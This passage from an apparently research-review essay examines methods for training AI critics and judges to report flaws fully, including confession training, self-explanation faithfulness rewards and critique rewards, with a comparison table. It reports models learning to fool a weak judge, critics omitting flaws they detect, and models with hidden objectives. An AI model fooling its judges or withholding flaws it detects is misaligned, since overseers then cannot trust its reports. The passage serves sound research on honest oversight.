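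Second judges may also be poor at detecting omissions. *C2-Faith* (2026) deleted steps from sound reasoning and found that judges consistently overrated how complete the remaining reasoning was. If second judges make the same error with critiques, they will reward incomplete ones too generously.

A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues argued that a model asked to judge or confess may say what a human would have said after looking only at the obvious signs. If it answers "this is fine", or names a trivial fault as the worst one, checking that answer is as hard as checking the original work.

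Barak and colleagues argue that training can favor honest confessions even if the judge is easy to fool. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward as long as the judge confirms it more than half the time. That is likely when a model cheated on purpose, because it can usually show how it did so. They tested this on the word-count task by using the same weak judge to reward both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its failures.

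This is the most direct test of the objection, and its result favours the developers. But anyone can count words once a confession points to the sentence, and a subtle flaw may be harder to verify. Suppose the judge notices an omitted flaw 1 percent of the time but mistakes an honest explanation of one for a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If both are penalised equally, the critic does better by staying silent. A large bonus for reporting the most serious flaw that the judge can confirm might make reporting the better choice.

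Sun and colleagues tested whether critiques depend on the evidence they cite. They made small edits to answers in 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the critique changed with it. Training raised the share of updated critiques from 64.5 to 88.9 percent for one critic and from 87.2 to 93.4 percent for another. A critic that gave stock reasons would do badly on this test. However, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

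Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, base the reward on the model's own behaviour instead. They ask a question twice, inserting a word the second time, such as "secretly" in a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the word changes the model's answer from kindness to taking credit, they reward the model for mentioning the word in its explanation. If the answer stays the same, they reward it for leaving the word out.

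This training raised the correlation between what affected the answer and what the explanation mentioned from near zero to as much as 0.66. The effect carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly, if at all, to other kinds of insertion, such as a user's opinion. Cheah and colleagues also trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to answer this question well but still didn't mention the insertions in their explanations. So training a critic to recognise an influence may not be enough to make it report that influence.

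To adapt this to critics, researchers could insert a flaw into an answer and reward the critic for naming the flaw whenever it lowers the critic's score. A critic that ignored the flaw and didn't mention it would also earn the reward, so researchers would need to reward correct verdicts too.

### What each reward penalises

The table shows which failures each method discourages.

| Method | Omission | Invention |
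|---|---|---|
| Matching human points (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, for points the expert made | Only ahead of a matching reason |
| Key points (*EnGRICH*) | Yes, but less than misstatement | Only if it misstates a key point |
| Reference explanation (Lai and colleagues) | Yes, for the main reasons | Not directly |
| Soundness, coverage and support (Sun and colleagues) | Yes, for issues another model listed | Yes |
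| Meta-verifier (Shao and colleagues) | Only if the score is also wrong | Yes |
| Confession (OpenAI) | Yes, for broken instructions | Yes |
| Disclosure of influences (Cheah and colleagues) | Yes, for an inserted influence | Yes, for an influence that had no effect |

Even when a reward penalises omission, a critic that reports more may have learned to detect more rather than to withhold less. Wang and colleagues' critic also made better choices on JudgeBench, so its detection probably improved. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a reward for accurate self-critique helped raise the share of its own mathematics answers that a model flagged as wrong from 4 to 21 percent, when 29 percent were actually wrong. The model may have been omitting errors it could already detect, or it may have learned to find them.

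The pairs of flawed and sound answers used to measure detection could show whether training improved a critic's detection or its reporting. If the critic became no better at choosing the sound answer but named more of the flaws, training would have made it omit fewer of the flaws it detects.

Other remedies don't train the critic to report more of what it detects. Mixed panels and repeated reviews mainly improve detection. Settling the evidence before scoring keeps irrelevant labels from affecting the verdict. Reading the critic's internal states may let an outside observer find problems that the critic detected but didn't report.

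### From proofs to harm and honesty

Mathematics suits these methods because an expert can confirm that a step is wrong. Harm is harder to judge, since people may disagree about both the verdict and the reasons. On the safety part of RM-Bench, Wang and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter critic scored 93.6 percent with either reward, and their smaller critic improved from 91.7 to 93.2 percent. Sun and colleagues' method raised one critic's score by 1.2 points over verdict-only training and a weaker critic's by 6.6. These scores measure only verdicts, so we don't know whether the critics also reported harms more fully.

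Better reasons don't transfer easily to subjective work either. On material like its training data, Wang and colleagues' critic matched 12.1 percentage points more of the points humans made than it had before training. The gain on creative writing was only 1.4 percentage points, and the main benefit was avoiding the 7.1-point drop that came with verdict-only training.

Some flaws in honesty, such as invented citations, are as easy to check as a step in a proof. A second critic with a search tool could confirm that the Brown and Wilson article doesn't exist, so DeepSeek's approach should work reasonably well for them. But a search can't settle whether an answer is condescending or gives too much weight to one side. The second critic can only give another opinion on those questions, so the reward trains the first critic to predict that opinion.

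Developers could train critics to report checkable flaws and hope that the critics learn to report other flaws too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that models trained to admit simple factual mistakes also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. But Cheah and colleagues found weak transfer between kinds of insertion, which suggests that developers shouldn't rely on this approach to generalize.
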